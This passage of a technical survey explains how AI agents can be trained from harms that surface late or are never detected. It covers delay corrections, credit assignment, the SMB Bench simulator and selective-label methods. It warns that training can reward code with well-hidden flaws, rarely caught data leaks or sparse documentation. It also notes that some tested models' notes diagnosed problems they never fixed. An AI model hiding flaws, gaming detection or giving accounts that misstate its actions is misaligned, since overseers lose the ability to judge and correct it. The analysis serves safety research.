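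These corrections help least with the slowest cases. Wang and colleagues sorted late purchases into five groups by delay and checked how well their label-correcting model identified each group. Its score fell from 0.87 for the quickest group to 0.78 for the slowest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. One likely reason is that a purchase made after the real deadline counts as a negative in the corrector's own training data. The two-part version of DEFUSE works best when the deadline for purchases is a week or less, and with a 30-day deadline it closed only 37% of the gap.

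The most relevant of the newer methods deals with refunds, which are much closer to harms than purchases are because they arrive late and overturn a label that looked good. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents newly published Taobao records that follow each click to any purchase and refund. If $p_v$ is the chance of a purchase and $p_r$ the chance that the buyer then wants a refund, the chance of a purchase that lasts is $p_v(1-p_r)$. The paper's method, TESLA, corrects each stage for its own delay. It closed about 12 percentage points more of the gap than the best earlier method. In a simpler comparison, a model that predicted lasting purchases directly overestimated their number by 24%, while one that predicted the two stages separately overestimated it by 4%.

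*Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) predicts how much people spend rather than whether they buy. This is relevant to harms because they also differ in size, and nearly all the earlier methods predict only whether an event happens.

### The coding assistant after 90 days

Suppose the assistant made all 10,000 changes on the same day, and 90 days have passed. With an average delay of 1,460 days, the share of flaws that have surfaced is

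$$1 - \exp(-90/1460) = 0.0598$$

or about 6%. Of the 200 flaws, people have found about 12. A trainer who labels everything else harmless gets a rate of 0.12%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 17. Dividing by 0.0598 gives 2.0%, the right answer. This is Chapelle's model in its simplest form, with the same $p$ and $\lambda$ for every change.

Twelve is a small number, though. If people find flaws independently of one another, a count of 12 has a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 21. Dividing those by 0.0598 gives anything from 104 to 351 flaws, or a rate between 1.0% and 3.5%. That interval takes the four-year delay as given. If the trainer sees the same 12 flaws and assumes a different average delay, the estimate moves even further:

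| Assumed average delay | Share found after 90 days | Estimated flaws | Estimated rate | 95% interval from the count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11.6% | 103 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 4 years | 6.0% | 201 | 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| 8 years | 3.0% | 395 | 4.0% | 2.0% to 6.9% |

The estimate also depends on the first 90 days of the curve, so getting the average right is not enough. On a Weibull curve with the same four-year average, if the discovery rate falls slightly as flaws age (a shape value of 0.8), 11% surface within 90 days and the estimate is 107 flaws. If the rate rises slightly (a shape value of 1.2), 3% surface within 90 days and the estimate is 372. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, but an approximate fit does not rule out either shape.

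The 12 flaws themselves cannot show which row of the table is right. When the window is short compared with the delay, $1-\exp(-\lambda e)$ is very close to $\lambda e$, so the share of changes with a recorded flaw is about

$$p\,\lambda\,e$$

The trainer knows $e$ and can estimate the product of $p$ and $\lambda$, but not $p$ or $\lambda$ separately. If there were half as many flaws and people found them twice as fast, the record would be practically the same. So with a short window, the trainer cannot distinguish rare harms found quickly from common harms found slowly.

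The exact dates of discovery add almost no information about the average delay. If the average delay were two years, the flaws found in the first 90 days would surface on day 44.1 on average. If it were eight years, they would surface on day 44.8. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 11,000 discovered flaws, and therefore about nine million code changes, and would work only if the delay curve were exactly exponential.

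Waiting would eventually show which row of the table is true. The total found after one year would be 41, 44 or 46, depending on the row, and those totals are too close to tell apart. After four years it would be 89, 127 or 156, and the trainer could distinguish at least the lowest from the highest. But the trainer would have to wait about as long as the delay, and the correction was meant to avoid that wait.

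Gaikwad's theory has the same difficulty. Its guarantees on the trainer's performance assume that somebody supplies the true probability that an unlabeled action is harmful, and Gaikwad leaves open when delayed data alone can provide it. The theory also covers paying for some labels early, which avoids the problem. A thorough audit of 600 randomly chosen changes should find about 12 flaws, the same number that would surface from waiting 90 days on all 10,000, and the trainer can turn that count into a rate without a delay curve. This works only if the auditors are able to find the flaws.

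### From purchases to harms

Labels in advertising have a deadline. Safari and colleagues say Chapelle's model assumes that a click cannot lead to a purchase after a fixed period, and that the period is long enough that hardly any purchases come later. The industry makes this true by definition, since a purchase on day 31 doesn't count. Card fraud has a similar deadline, the 120-day limit on disputes. A software flaw can surface after 15 years, so Defer would never have a final negative label to enter. ULC would run, but its corrections would be poor. If its pretend deadline were a year before the real one, only about 22% of the remaining flaws would surface in between, and the corrector would estimate the risk of clean-looking changes at about a fifth of its true level.

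Loans don't follow the exponential curve for a different reason: the 90-day threshold for default means that almost no loan can default in its first three months. Under a constant-rate model, three months without a default would count as mild evidence that a borrower is safe, when it is almost no evidence.

Correcting for delayed labels can work even when the outcome is rare, provided there is enough data. In Wang and colleagues' Criteo data, about 23% of clicks led to a purchase. They also tested ULC on a game company's ads, where only 0.5% of clicks did, and it still beat the two strongest alternatives. That dataset had 2.4 million clicks, so it held around 12,000 purchases. A trainer with only 12 known flaws can estimate one average rate, but cannot learn how the rate or the delay varies between kinds of change, which a model needs to write safer code.

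Luo and colleagues trained their delay curve on past records, which is easy when a purchase and its refund both happen within a week. For vulnerabilities, past records mostly predate AI tools for writing and searching code, and they omit flaws that nobody found. The corrected 2% therefore covers only harms that will eventually surface, and including the rest requires a separate assumption.

The hardest difference is that the policy can change the delay. An advertising company's model chooses which ads to show but has little influence on how long a shopper takes to decide. A coding assistant writes the flaw, so it affects how hard the flaw is to find. Suppose a new version introduces just as many flaws but puts them in more complicated code, so that they take eight years to surface. After 90 days, people have found 6 instead of 12. The trainer applies the old four-year curve and concludes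 that the flaw rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. If that estimate feeds into the reward, training favours code with well-hidden flaws as much as code with half the flaws. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the reward depends on $p\lambda$.

The correction can also overestimate the flaw rate. If better bug-hunting tools cut the average delay to two years, people find 23 flaws in the first 90 days, and the old curve gives an estimated rate of 3.9%. The assistant then appears twice as dangerous as before, although the only change is that people find its flaws sooner.

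Even in advertising, the delay and the rate are related. Luo and colleagues found that users who often ask for refunds also ask for them sooner, and that users who buy often buy more quickly. TESLA uses this relationship, which it can estimate from past records, but someone training a new coding assistant has no such records.

### Why the newest version looks safest

Without any correction, a list of recorded harms by version makes newer versions look steadily safer even if they aren't. Suppose a developer has released several versions of the coding assistant, each of which made 10,000 changes at launch and introduced 200 flaws. People have found about 126 of the flaws from the version released four years ago, 79 from the one released two years ago, 44 from last year's, and 12 from the one released 90 days ago. An overseer would see recorded flaws fall by 90% from the oldest version to the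 newest, although every version is equally safe.

Correcting for the delay removes this illusion only if the assumed delay curve is right. If the curve is wrong, the corrected number is misleading too, and it is easier to trust because its formula visibly allows for the missing labels. An overseer who sees "2.0%, corrected for delay" cannot tell that assuming a different average delay would have given 1% or 4%. Anyone reporting such an estimate should show it under several curves, especially if a decision to release the model depends on it.

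A developer can partly test a curve on old versions by using only their first 90 days of records to predict how many flaws people would have found by now. This test can show that a curve is wrong, but a curve that passes may still be wrong for the newest version, whose flaws may be easier or harder to find. The developer can also compare all versions at the same age, for example by counting only the flaws found in each one's first 90 days. This requires no curve because the unknown share cancels out, but it works only if flaws take equally long to find in each version. Neither method can therefore detect that a new version's flaws are better hidden.

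The problem is worst right after release, when people most want an answer. If no flaws have been recorded after 30 days, there could still be up to about 147 hidden ones in 10,000 changes under the four-year curve, or 293 under the eight-year curve, at 95% confidence. The overseer can't tell from a month without reports which curve is right.

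## Tracing a late harm back to the action that caused it

The corrections for late labels assume that once a harm appears, the trainer knows which action caused it. That holds in advertising, where the company links each purchase to a click. The cause is harder to identify in code. An agent may make thousands of changes to a project before somebody steals customer data, and the theft does not show which change let the attacker in. The cause may also be an early choice, such as how the program checks passwords, that did no damage until a later change relied on it. The trainer has to decide how much of the penalty each action gets, a problem called credit assignment.

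### What discounting does to a four-year delay

The default in reinforcement learning is to divide the penalty by time. Because of the discount factor $\gamma$, a penalty that arrives $k$ days after an action counts for only $\gamma^k$ of its full size. With $\gamma = 0.99$ a day and the coding assistant's average delay of 1,460 days, that is

$$0.99^{1460} \approx 0.00000042$$

or less than half a millionth. A penalty of a million points would count for less than an immediate penalty of half a point.

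| $\gamma$ per day | Weight after 90 days | Weight after 1 year | Weight after 1,460 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40% | 2.5% | 0.00004% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 69% | 23% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

Some flaws surface sooner than the four-year average, and these keep more of their weight. If delays are exponentially distributed with that average, the expected weight at a discount factor of 0.99 per day is 6.4%. But 62% of that comes from the 6% of flaws that people find in the first 90 days, so training would mostly discourage flaws that are quick to find.

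Discounting also puts the blame in the wrong place. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out that discounting uses time as a stand-in for cause, so the most recent action gets the most blame. If a theft happens four years after the change that allowed it, a harmless change made the day before the theft gets more than two million times as much of the penalty as the change that allowed it. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about language-model agents, that discounting does not separate what the different steps of a run contributed.

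### Why removing the discount adds noise

With $\gamma = 1$, every action receives the full amount of every penalty that comes after it. Suppose the trainer gives the coding assistant one score for each batch of 10,000 changes, subtracting one point per flaw. The number of flaws varies by chance between batches, with a standard deviation of about 14, while a single flawed change lowers the score by only 1. Reliably detecting that one-point difference would take about 3,100 batches with the change and 3,100 without it.

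A learner can avoid some of this noise with temporal-difference learning, which predicts future reward at each step and corrects each prediction using the next one. A late penalty first changes the prediction just before it, and repeated updates carry the change back to earlier predictions. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates this takes can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the delay.

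Many language models train with a cruder method called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and every word of an attempt gets the same credit, based on how far the attempt's score was above or below the group's average. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, finds that this works reasonably well when the model writes a single answer. Agents take many more steps, averaging about 64 turns in one software-engineering set-up that the survey cites. If a wrong command at turn 3 made such an attempt fail, dozens of correct turns after it would get the same penalty. Zhang estimates that in a 100-turn task with a single pass or fail at the end, the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker, relative to the noise, than in a one-turn task.

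### Return redistribution

RUDDER moves the penalty to the point in the record where the harm became likely. It starts with finished runs whose total reward, called the return, the trainer already knows. A second model reads each run from the beginning and predicts the final return after every step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward:

$$c_t = \hat{R}_t - \hat{R}_{t-1}$$

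Here $\hat{R}_t$ is the prediction after step $t$. The last prediction is rarely exactly right, so the trainer adds the remaining difference as a final reward. The rewards then add up to the original return, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

Suppose an agent makes four changes to a program, and a data theft later costs 100 points:

| Step | Predicted return after it | Redistributed reward |
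|---|---|---|
| Change 1 adds a login page | −2 | −2 |
| Change 2 pastes users' text into a database command | −40 | −38 |
| Change 3 corrects a spelling mistake | −40 | 0 |
| Change 4 filters out some dangerous text | −25 | +15 |
| The theft happens | −100 | −75 |

The total is still −100, but change 2 now gets a large penalty and change 4 gets some credit for reducing the risk. The −75 at the end reflects chance, since the model predicted a theft in only a quarter of such cases. If its predictions are right on average, such remainders cancel out over many runs. The policy then no longer has to account for later rewards, because the immediate reward for each change already includes its expected consequences.

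In one artificial task used to test RUDDER, an agent makes 20 moves and only the first two matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the right pair far faster than the other methods tested. Across 52 Atari video games, it learned faster than a standard method in 32 and finished with a higher average score in 29, so its overall advantage was modest. The advantage was clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the points come at the end and RUDDER reassigned them to the actions that steered the ball.

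Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistribution can create false reward signals, because any error in the predictions becomes a reward or a penalty for whichever step it falls on. Their prediction model also had trouble with very long sequences. For harms that take years to appear, it could learn only from old versions of the policy.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues work backwards from the outcome. Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $h(a \mid x, y)$ be the probability that it took that action, given that outcome $y$ followed. By Bayes' rule,

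$$\frac{h(a \mid x, y)}{\pi(a \mid x)} = \frac{P(y \text{ follows, given } a)}{P(y \text{ follows})}$$

The ratio is 1 if the action has no bearing on the outcome and above 1 if the action makes the outcome more likely. The method multiplies each later reward or penalty by the ratio minus 1, so an irrelevant action gets no credit or blame, however recently it happened.

Suppose the coding assistant pastes users' text into a database command in 5% of the programs where it could, and 1% of all those programs later suffer a theft, which carries a penalty of 100 points. Among the programs with a theft, 40% contain the risky command. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so the command raises the risk of theft from 1% to 8%. Compared with the assistant's usual behaviour, the command adds an expected penalty of 0.01 × (8 − 1) × 100 = 7 points. If short variable names appear in 30% of all the programs and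 in 30% of those with a theft, their ratio is 1 and their added penalty is zero.

The same theft also provides information about choices the assistant did not make in that program, which helps when harms are rare. In the researchers' test of delayed effects, the first choice decided the final reward, and the steps in between looked alike and added random noise. The method above performed best as the noise increased. A variant that conditioned on the total return did no better than the standard method, because it also had to learn the pattern of the noise. These were small diagnostic tasks with only a few steps, and the researchers left larger tasks to later work.

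### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Zhang counts 56 methods for language-model credit assignment between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of them designed at least partly for agents. Many adapt one of these two ideas. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's redistribution to segments of a model's written reasoning. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) spreads a conversation's final reward over its turns and, like RUDDER, keeps the total unchanged. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention (its internal weighting of earlier text) to decide which steps mattered. It keeps the full final reward and adds positive or negative rewards to earlier steps, so the total can change.

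The hindsight idea needs an estimate of $h$, which used to require a separate model. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, instead put the successful outcome into the agent's prompt and measure the probability that the agent's model then assigns to each action it took. Actions that score above the run's average get more credit. With a small open model, this method had a success rate of 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. GRPO reached 66.1% and 77.6%, and the best earlier method reached 72.8% and 90.8%.

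The method is less suited to tracing harms. It works backward only from successes, and it cancels negative hindsight signals in runs that succeeded. If an agent fixes a bug but opens a security hole, the run counts as a success, so the method would cancel any negative signal for the action that opened the hole.

An action's apparent effect also depends on everything that happens afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to step-by-step credit when later chance events explain most of the variation in outcomes, which improved results on three simulated tasks. If a harm depends on four years of other people's decisions, the same rule would probably leave very little credit for any single step.

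### What delay alone costs

Delay is a smaller problem when we already know which action caused the harm. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) study a learner that makes a series of choices and receives the feedback on each one late. They measure its regret, or how much less reward it collects than the best fixed strategy would have.

In the stochastic case, each option's results vary by chance around a fixed average. Delay then only adds to the regret:

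$$\text{regret with delay} \le \text{regret without delay} + \sum_i \Delta_i\, G_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is than the best one, and $G_i$ is the expected maximum number of results for option $i$ that are outstanding at once. A learner that makes one choice a day and waits 1,460 days for each result never has more than 1,460 outstanding. It may make that many extra bad choices per inferior option, but the extra cost stops growing however long it continues.

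In the adversarial case, where results can change over time in any way, delay multiplies the regret. If the regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices, as it typically does, the bound becomes $\sqrt{G+1}$ times as large, or about 38 times for the same learner. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes a tighter bound, in which delay adds a separate term that still grows with the number of choices. Software security probably falls between the two cases, because attackers change their methods.

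The results depend on the generous assumption that every piece of feedback comes with the date of the choice it belongs to. They also require that the average delay be finite and that a choice not change the situations the learner faces later. A real agent's choices do change those situations, which is much of what makes attribution hard.

### SMB Bench

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulator, SMB Bench, to test whether agents can trace late harms to their own decisions. A language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. It starts a new conversation each morning, with a dashboard and its saved notes. It can search the business records, order from suppliers and decide which customers to protect. If a protected customer's order falls short, the simulator buys the missing goods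 locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

The wholesaler has six restaurant and catering customers. In some versions of the simulation, a customer who receives too little gradually orders less. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, orders have fallen by two-thirds. The damage from empty shelves is harder to see, because the sales records don't include shoppers who wanted something that was out of stock.

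Each of six businesses runs under three conditions: normal, customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters. Customers react to short deliveries in customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters, but not in normal ones. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The model sees the same information on the first day in all three conditions, so a later difference in its behaviour can show whether it has responded to the consequences. The simulator can also restore any morning exactly and rerun it with a different decision.

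Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models and obtained 859 valid runs. Three models earned more on average than a fixed rule that orders according to recent demand, keeps no notes and never adapts:

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Solver that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
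| Fixed rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an earlier simulator, gave a similar result. It had older models run a software start-up for 500 simulated days. Only three models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and none matched a simple rule-based program.

Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters, played by nine of the models, in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. In 12 (3.7%), it wrote this and extended protection to all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 noted the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it that quickly. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and did not turn protection on until day 71.

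Some models protected customers early and had little left to correct. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon covered every customer and GPT-6 Astra covered 93.5% of what customers ordered. The 3.7% therefore does not mean that the models left customers exposed in all the other quarters.

The normal quarters provide a stricter test, because a model that learns from lost customers should increase its protection more in quarters where customers react than in those where they do not. Between day 14 and day 88, the difference between the two increases averaged 1.5 percentage points across the nine models, and no model's 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero. Claude Fable 5.1 raised its protection by 13.2 points in customer-loss quarters but by 25.6 points in normal ones, so the first increase is not good evidence that it learned from lost customers.

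The researchers used replay to measure the financial effect of inaction. They found 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after a week of shortages, that it should stock more of a product, but the models raised the order in only 8 of them. When the researchers restored those mornings and placed the orders that the notes called for, the business ended the quarter better off by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

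### Training from archived mornings

Bansal and colleagues then used the archived runs to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Their first attempts failed. When they rewarded single restocking decisions, the score for those decisions rose while 90-day profit fell. When they trained an earlier Qwen model to copy 65,235 recorded actions from successful runs, 17 of 24 test runs broke down before the end of the quarter and none beat the original run.

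The method that worked better restores a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an archived run and has the model play on from there four times. All four continuations begin with the same stock, cash and customers and face the same random events, so any difference in profit comes from what the model does after the branch. A continuation scores $R = 1$ if it ends with more profit than the archived run and $R = 0$ if it does not. Its training signal is

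$$A = \frac{R - \bar{R}}{\bar{R}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average score of the four. If only one succeeds, it gets +3 and the others get −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, training learns nothing from that morning.

In one example, the archived run lost $3,632 over the quarter. Of four continuations from day 60, two lost less ($2,725 and $2,883), and each got +1. The other two lost more ($3,725 and $3,737), and each got −1. One had switched off customer protection, and the other had run out of cash. Each score still applies to everything the model wrote between the branch and day 89, so sensible orders in a continuation that got −1 are penalized too. Branching late in the quarter reduces the number of sensible actions penalized this way but does not eliminate them.

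The researchers tested the trained and untrained models for 12 quarters each, under the same instructions, on a business kept out of training. The untrained model withdrew protection from a customer 5.8 times per quarter, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one. Profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about $700 to an increase of about $3,700. The trained model still lost an average of $4,495 a quarter. It protected its customers but kept too little stock to do so cheaply, and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra.

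### Replay in a simulator and its substitutes in the world

Replay solves attribution because it supplies the comparison that an ordinary record lacks. Zhang defines an action's contribution as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state}\right]$$

which is the average difference in outcome between taking action $a$ and taking some alternative $a'$ from the same starting point. A simulator can run both. Zhang's proof that this gives the right answer requires restoring the whole state, including parts the agent cannot see, and following the same rules afterwards. Giving an agent the same text again is not enough if the files or websites it works with have since changed.

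Outside a simulator, developers can rebuild a four-year-old version of a program, but they can't recreate its users and attackers from that time. They do have logs, but Zhang shows that developers may not be able to tell from logs alone even whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose an assistant adds a security check to every program that handles payments and to no others, the log does not record which programs handle payments, and no program is ever broken into. Two explanations fit this log equally well. The check may have prevented a break-in to every payment program, and would have made no difference in the other programs. Or the payment programs may never have needed the check, and adding it to the others would have made them vulnerable.

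Learning from logs therefore works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and if each action had some chance of being chosen in each situation. Randomised variation meets both conditions by design. For example, a developer could randomly assign each new project to version A or version B of the coding assistant. If 2% of A's changes and 1% of B's contain a flaw, and flaws take four years on average to surface, the developer would need about 39,000 changes from each version to detect the difference reliably after 90 days. After four years, 3,700 would be enough. This assumes that flaws from both versions are equally easy to find.

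For effects that take longer, the developer can keep a holdout group, a random share of customers who stay on the old version for years while everyone else gets the new one. Whichever group has the less safe version bears extra risk during that time. Holdouts also work poorly for misinformation, because people in one group talk to people in the other. Assigning whole towns or communities to one version reduces this mixing but leaves far fewer units to compare.

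Both designs need logs of the model version, its instructions, the change it made and any later edits by people. These logs must be kept until the harm appears, which for some vulnerabilities takes more than ten years. Even with good logs, someone still has to find the code change that introduced a known flaw. A trial shows only that one version causes more harm on average than another. That is enough to choose between versions, but it gives the trainer one comparison, while replay could give thousands.

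### Penalties on bystanders, and warnings that change nothing

Penalizing an action that came before a harm without causing it still changes the policy. Random mistakes of this kind tend to cancel out over many runs, but systematic ones do not, and some of the actions most likely to be wrongly penalized are those that help people find harms. Suppose that clear comments and thorough logs cut the average time to find a flaw from four years to two. After 90 days, well-documented code would have about twice as many recorded flaws as other code with the same number of real ones. A return predictor trained on those records would lower its forecast whenever the agent documented its work, and redistribution would turn that drop into a penalty. The agent would learn to document less, which would reduce recorded harms without making the code any safer.

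Auditing a random sample of both kinds of code can expose the error, provided the auditors can find flaws in poorly documented code too. But more accurate credit assignment also strengthens the incentive to pursue distant results through steps that overseers do not understand, which is one argument against training on late outcomes at all.

SMB Bench adds a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of a problem. In 57 of the 69 quarters in which a model correctly identified its short deliveries as the cause, it did not protect all its customers within three mornings. Someone reading only the notes might have assumed that a remedy would follow the diagnosis. The model's reasoning would also have revealed little of what training changed. The trained Qwen model recognised the effects of empty shelves about as often as before (85.6% of the time, against 84.7%), even though it withdrew protection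 far less.

The reasoning that an overseer can read may also be incomplete, because most companies show only a summary of it. Bansal and colleagues found 91 stocking decisions in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written in its notes why it was holding back an order, but none of the summaries gave the reason.

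## Learning when some harms are never observed

Nobody can trace a harm back to an action unless somebody notices the harm first. If a harm of size $H$ has detection probability $q$, the penalty that reaches the policy is, on average,

$$\text{expected penalty} = q \times H$$

Suppose the coding assistant can write a file-upload page in two ways. One version crashes when a customer picks an unusual file, and customers nearly always report the crash. The other lets strangers read customers' files, but people rarely discover the leak or work out where it came from.

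| Version | Real harm | Detection probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Leaks files | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Training favours the leak because its penalty is little more than half as large, even though it does ten times the harm. Training would penalise the leak more than the less harmful failure only if people caught more than 9% of the leaks.

The assistant does not have to intend to hide anything for this to happen. The leaky versions simply score better on average.

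In principle, the trainer can divide each recorded penalty by its detection probability $q$. The penalty for a recorded crash becomes 10 / 0.9, or about 11 points, the penalty for a recorded leak becomes 100 / 0.05 = 2,000, and the averages return to 10 and 100. But the trainer needs the right $q$ for each kind of harm. If the trainer believes that people catch 20% of leaks rather than 5%, the penalty for a recorded leak is 500 points and the average is only 25. If people never catch a leak, the average penalty is zero whatever the multiplier.

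### Refused borrowers

Lending has the longest history of work on unseen outcomes, because of the selective labels problem: a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Whether it can recover the missing outcomes depends on why they are missing. Let $x$ be what the lender has on file, $y$ the outcome (1 for default), and $a$ an indicator that is 1 if the lender approved the loan and so saw the outcome. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, use the standard definitions:

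- Missing completely at random: $P(a \mid x, y) = P(a)$, as if the lender approved loans by lottery.
- Missing at random: $P(a \mid x, y) = P(a \mid x)$. The decision depended only on the file, for example because a scoring model made every decision.
- Missing not at random: the decision also depended on something outside the file that is related to default. A loan officer might refuse an applicant over a court judgment that the model never sees.

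A lender usually can't tell from its data whether unrecorded information influenced its decisions, so it has to assume an answer.

Reject inference is the lenders' name for filling in outcomes for the applicants they refused. A hard cutoff gives every refused applicant a label according to whether a model trained on approved borrowers puts the risk above some threshold. Parcelling sorts refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and labels a share of each band as defaulters, and the lender can raise that share on the theory that refused applicants are riskier than they look. Self-learning labels only the cases the model is most confident about, retrains, and repeats. Reweighting invents no labels. It counts each approved borrower

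$$w(x) = \frac{\text{share of such people among all applicants}}{\text{share of such people among approved borrowers}}$$

times. If students are 20% of applicants and 5% of approved borrowers, each approved student counts four times. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and it has nothing to reweight where the lender approved nobody.

Testing these methods properly requires loans to people the lender would normally refuse. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas et al., 2019) used such data from Kreditech, a German company that had made 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. Of those borrowers, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the usual way. The table shows how often each model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing would score 0.5.

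| Treatment of refused applicants | Score on approved borrowers | Score on unscreened borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| Hard cutoff | 0.730 | 0.799 |
| Parcelling | 0.728 | 0.804 |
| Self-learning, adapted for lending | 0.736 | 0.807 |

The best method gained very little over ignoring the refused applicants. The larger problem is that a lender without the unscreened sample could not have told the good methods from the bad ones. Labelling every refused applicant a defaulter looked like an improvement when tested on approved borrowers, but it made performance much worse on unscreened ones. Across 28 variants of self-learning, a variant's rank on approved borrowers was almost unrelated to its rank on the unscreened sample.

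The unscreened borrowers, 66% of whom defaulted, must have differed from ordinary applicants in some way besides not being screened. Kreditech approved about 69% of its ordinary applicants, so even if every applicant it refused would have defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only 58%. Still, Kozodoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the later paper, which also used randomly approved loans. They concluded that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve scoring models and that lenders gain more by correcting how they evaluate those models. They estimated that using a corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to approve would raise profit by about 8%.

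### Loan officers who disagree

A lender can learn more if its loan officers differ in leniency and receive applications at random. Every officer then sees the same mix of applicants, so people a strict officer refuses resemble people a lenient colleague approves.

Let $a$ be the share of applicants an officer approves, and $b$ the share of all the officer's applicants who get a loan and then default. The officer's refused applicants, a share of $1 - a$, might all have repaid or all have defaulted. The default rate $p$ among applicants as a whole therefore satisfies

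$$b \;\le\; p \;\le\; b + (1 - a)$$

Suppose a strict officer approves 50% of applicants, and 2% of all applicants are approved and then default. The share $p$ of all applicants who would default if approved is then between 2% and 52%. If a lenient officer approves 90%, and 9% of all applicants are approved and then default, the range narrows to between 9% and 19%. If the lenient officer approves everybody the strict one would, the lenient officer's range is at least as tight at both ends, because each extra approval replaces an unknown outcome with a known one. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use such differences between decision-makers to derive bounds for each type of applicant, and train a model to perform as well as possible in the worst case the bounds allow.

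They also give a formula for a single answer, which for two officers is

$$p = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{a_2 - a_1} = \frac{9\% - 2\%}{90\% - 50\%} = 17.5\%$$

This is the default rate among the additional people whom only the lenient officer approves. It equals the rate for all applicants only if those people are typical, which is unlikely when officers are trying to refuse the riskiest applicants. If the two rates were equal in this example, 85% of the people whom both officers refuse would default. Chen and colleagues describe the assumptions behind the exact answer as too strong, so the range is safer to report.

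The same disagreement lets the lender compare a model fairly with the officers. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed the method, called contraction, with judges' bail decisions as the main example. In lending, it would start with the 90 applicants in 100 whom the lenient officer approved, because the lender knows their outcomes. The model would reject the 20 with the highest predicted risk, and the lender would compare defaults among the remaining 70 with those of an officer who approves 70 in 100. The method cannot test a model that would approve more people than the most lenient officer did.

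Security reviewers differ in thoroughness too, and a developer could assign code to them at random. The most thorough reviewer would then give the best lower limit on the number of flaws. The reviewers would not give a matching upper limit, because code that passes a review may still contain a flaw, whereas a repaid loan is known to be good.

### When the record holds only harmful cases

Software records usually have this one-sided form. Some changes have a known flaw, and the rest are a mixture of safe changes and flaws that nobody has found. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled cases. Let $s = 1$ if somebody has recorded a harm for an action, and let $c$ be the labelling rate, the share of harmful actions that get such a record. Since safe actions never get one,

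$$P(s = 1 \mid x) = c \times P(y = 1 \mid x)$$

and the trainer can recover the true risk by dividing:

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{P(s = 1 \mid x)}{c}$$

The trainer fits an ordinary model to predict how likely each action is to have a recorded harm, then divides its predictions by $c$. If people eventually find and trace a quarter of the coding assistant's 200 flaws, the record contains 50 flaws in 10,000 changes, or 0.5%. Dividing by 0.25 gives the true rate of 2%.

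The formula assumes that $c$ is the same for every kind of harmful action. Suppose half of the changes are to web pages, where people find 50% of flaws, and half are to encryption code, where they find 5%. Each half contains 100 flaws, so people record 50 and 5. The average labelling rate is 55 in 200, or 27.5%, and dividing the recorded flaw rates by it gives a risk of 3.6% for web pages and 0.36% for encryption. The total is right, but the predicted risk for encryption code is ten times lower than for web pages, although the two are equally dangerous. A trainer who used those predictions as penalties would recreate the problem of the crash and the leak.

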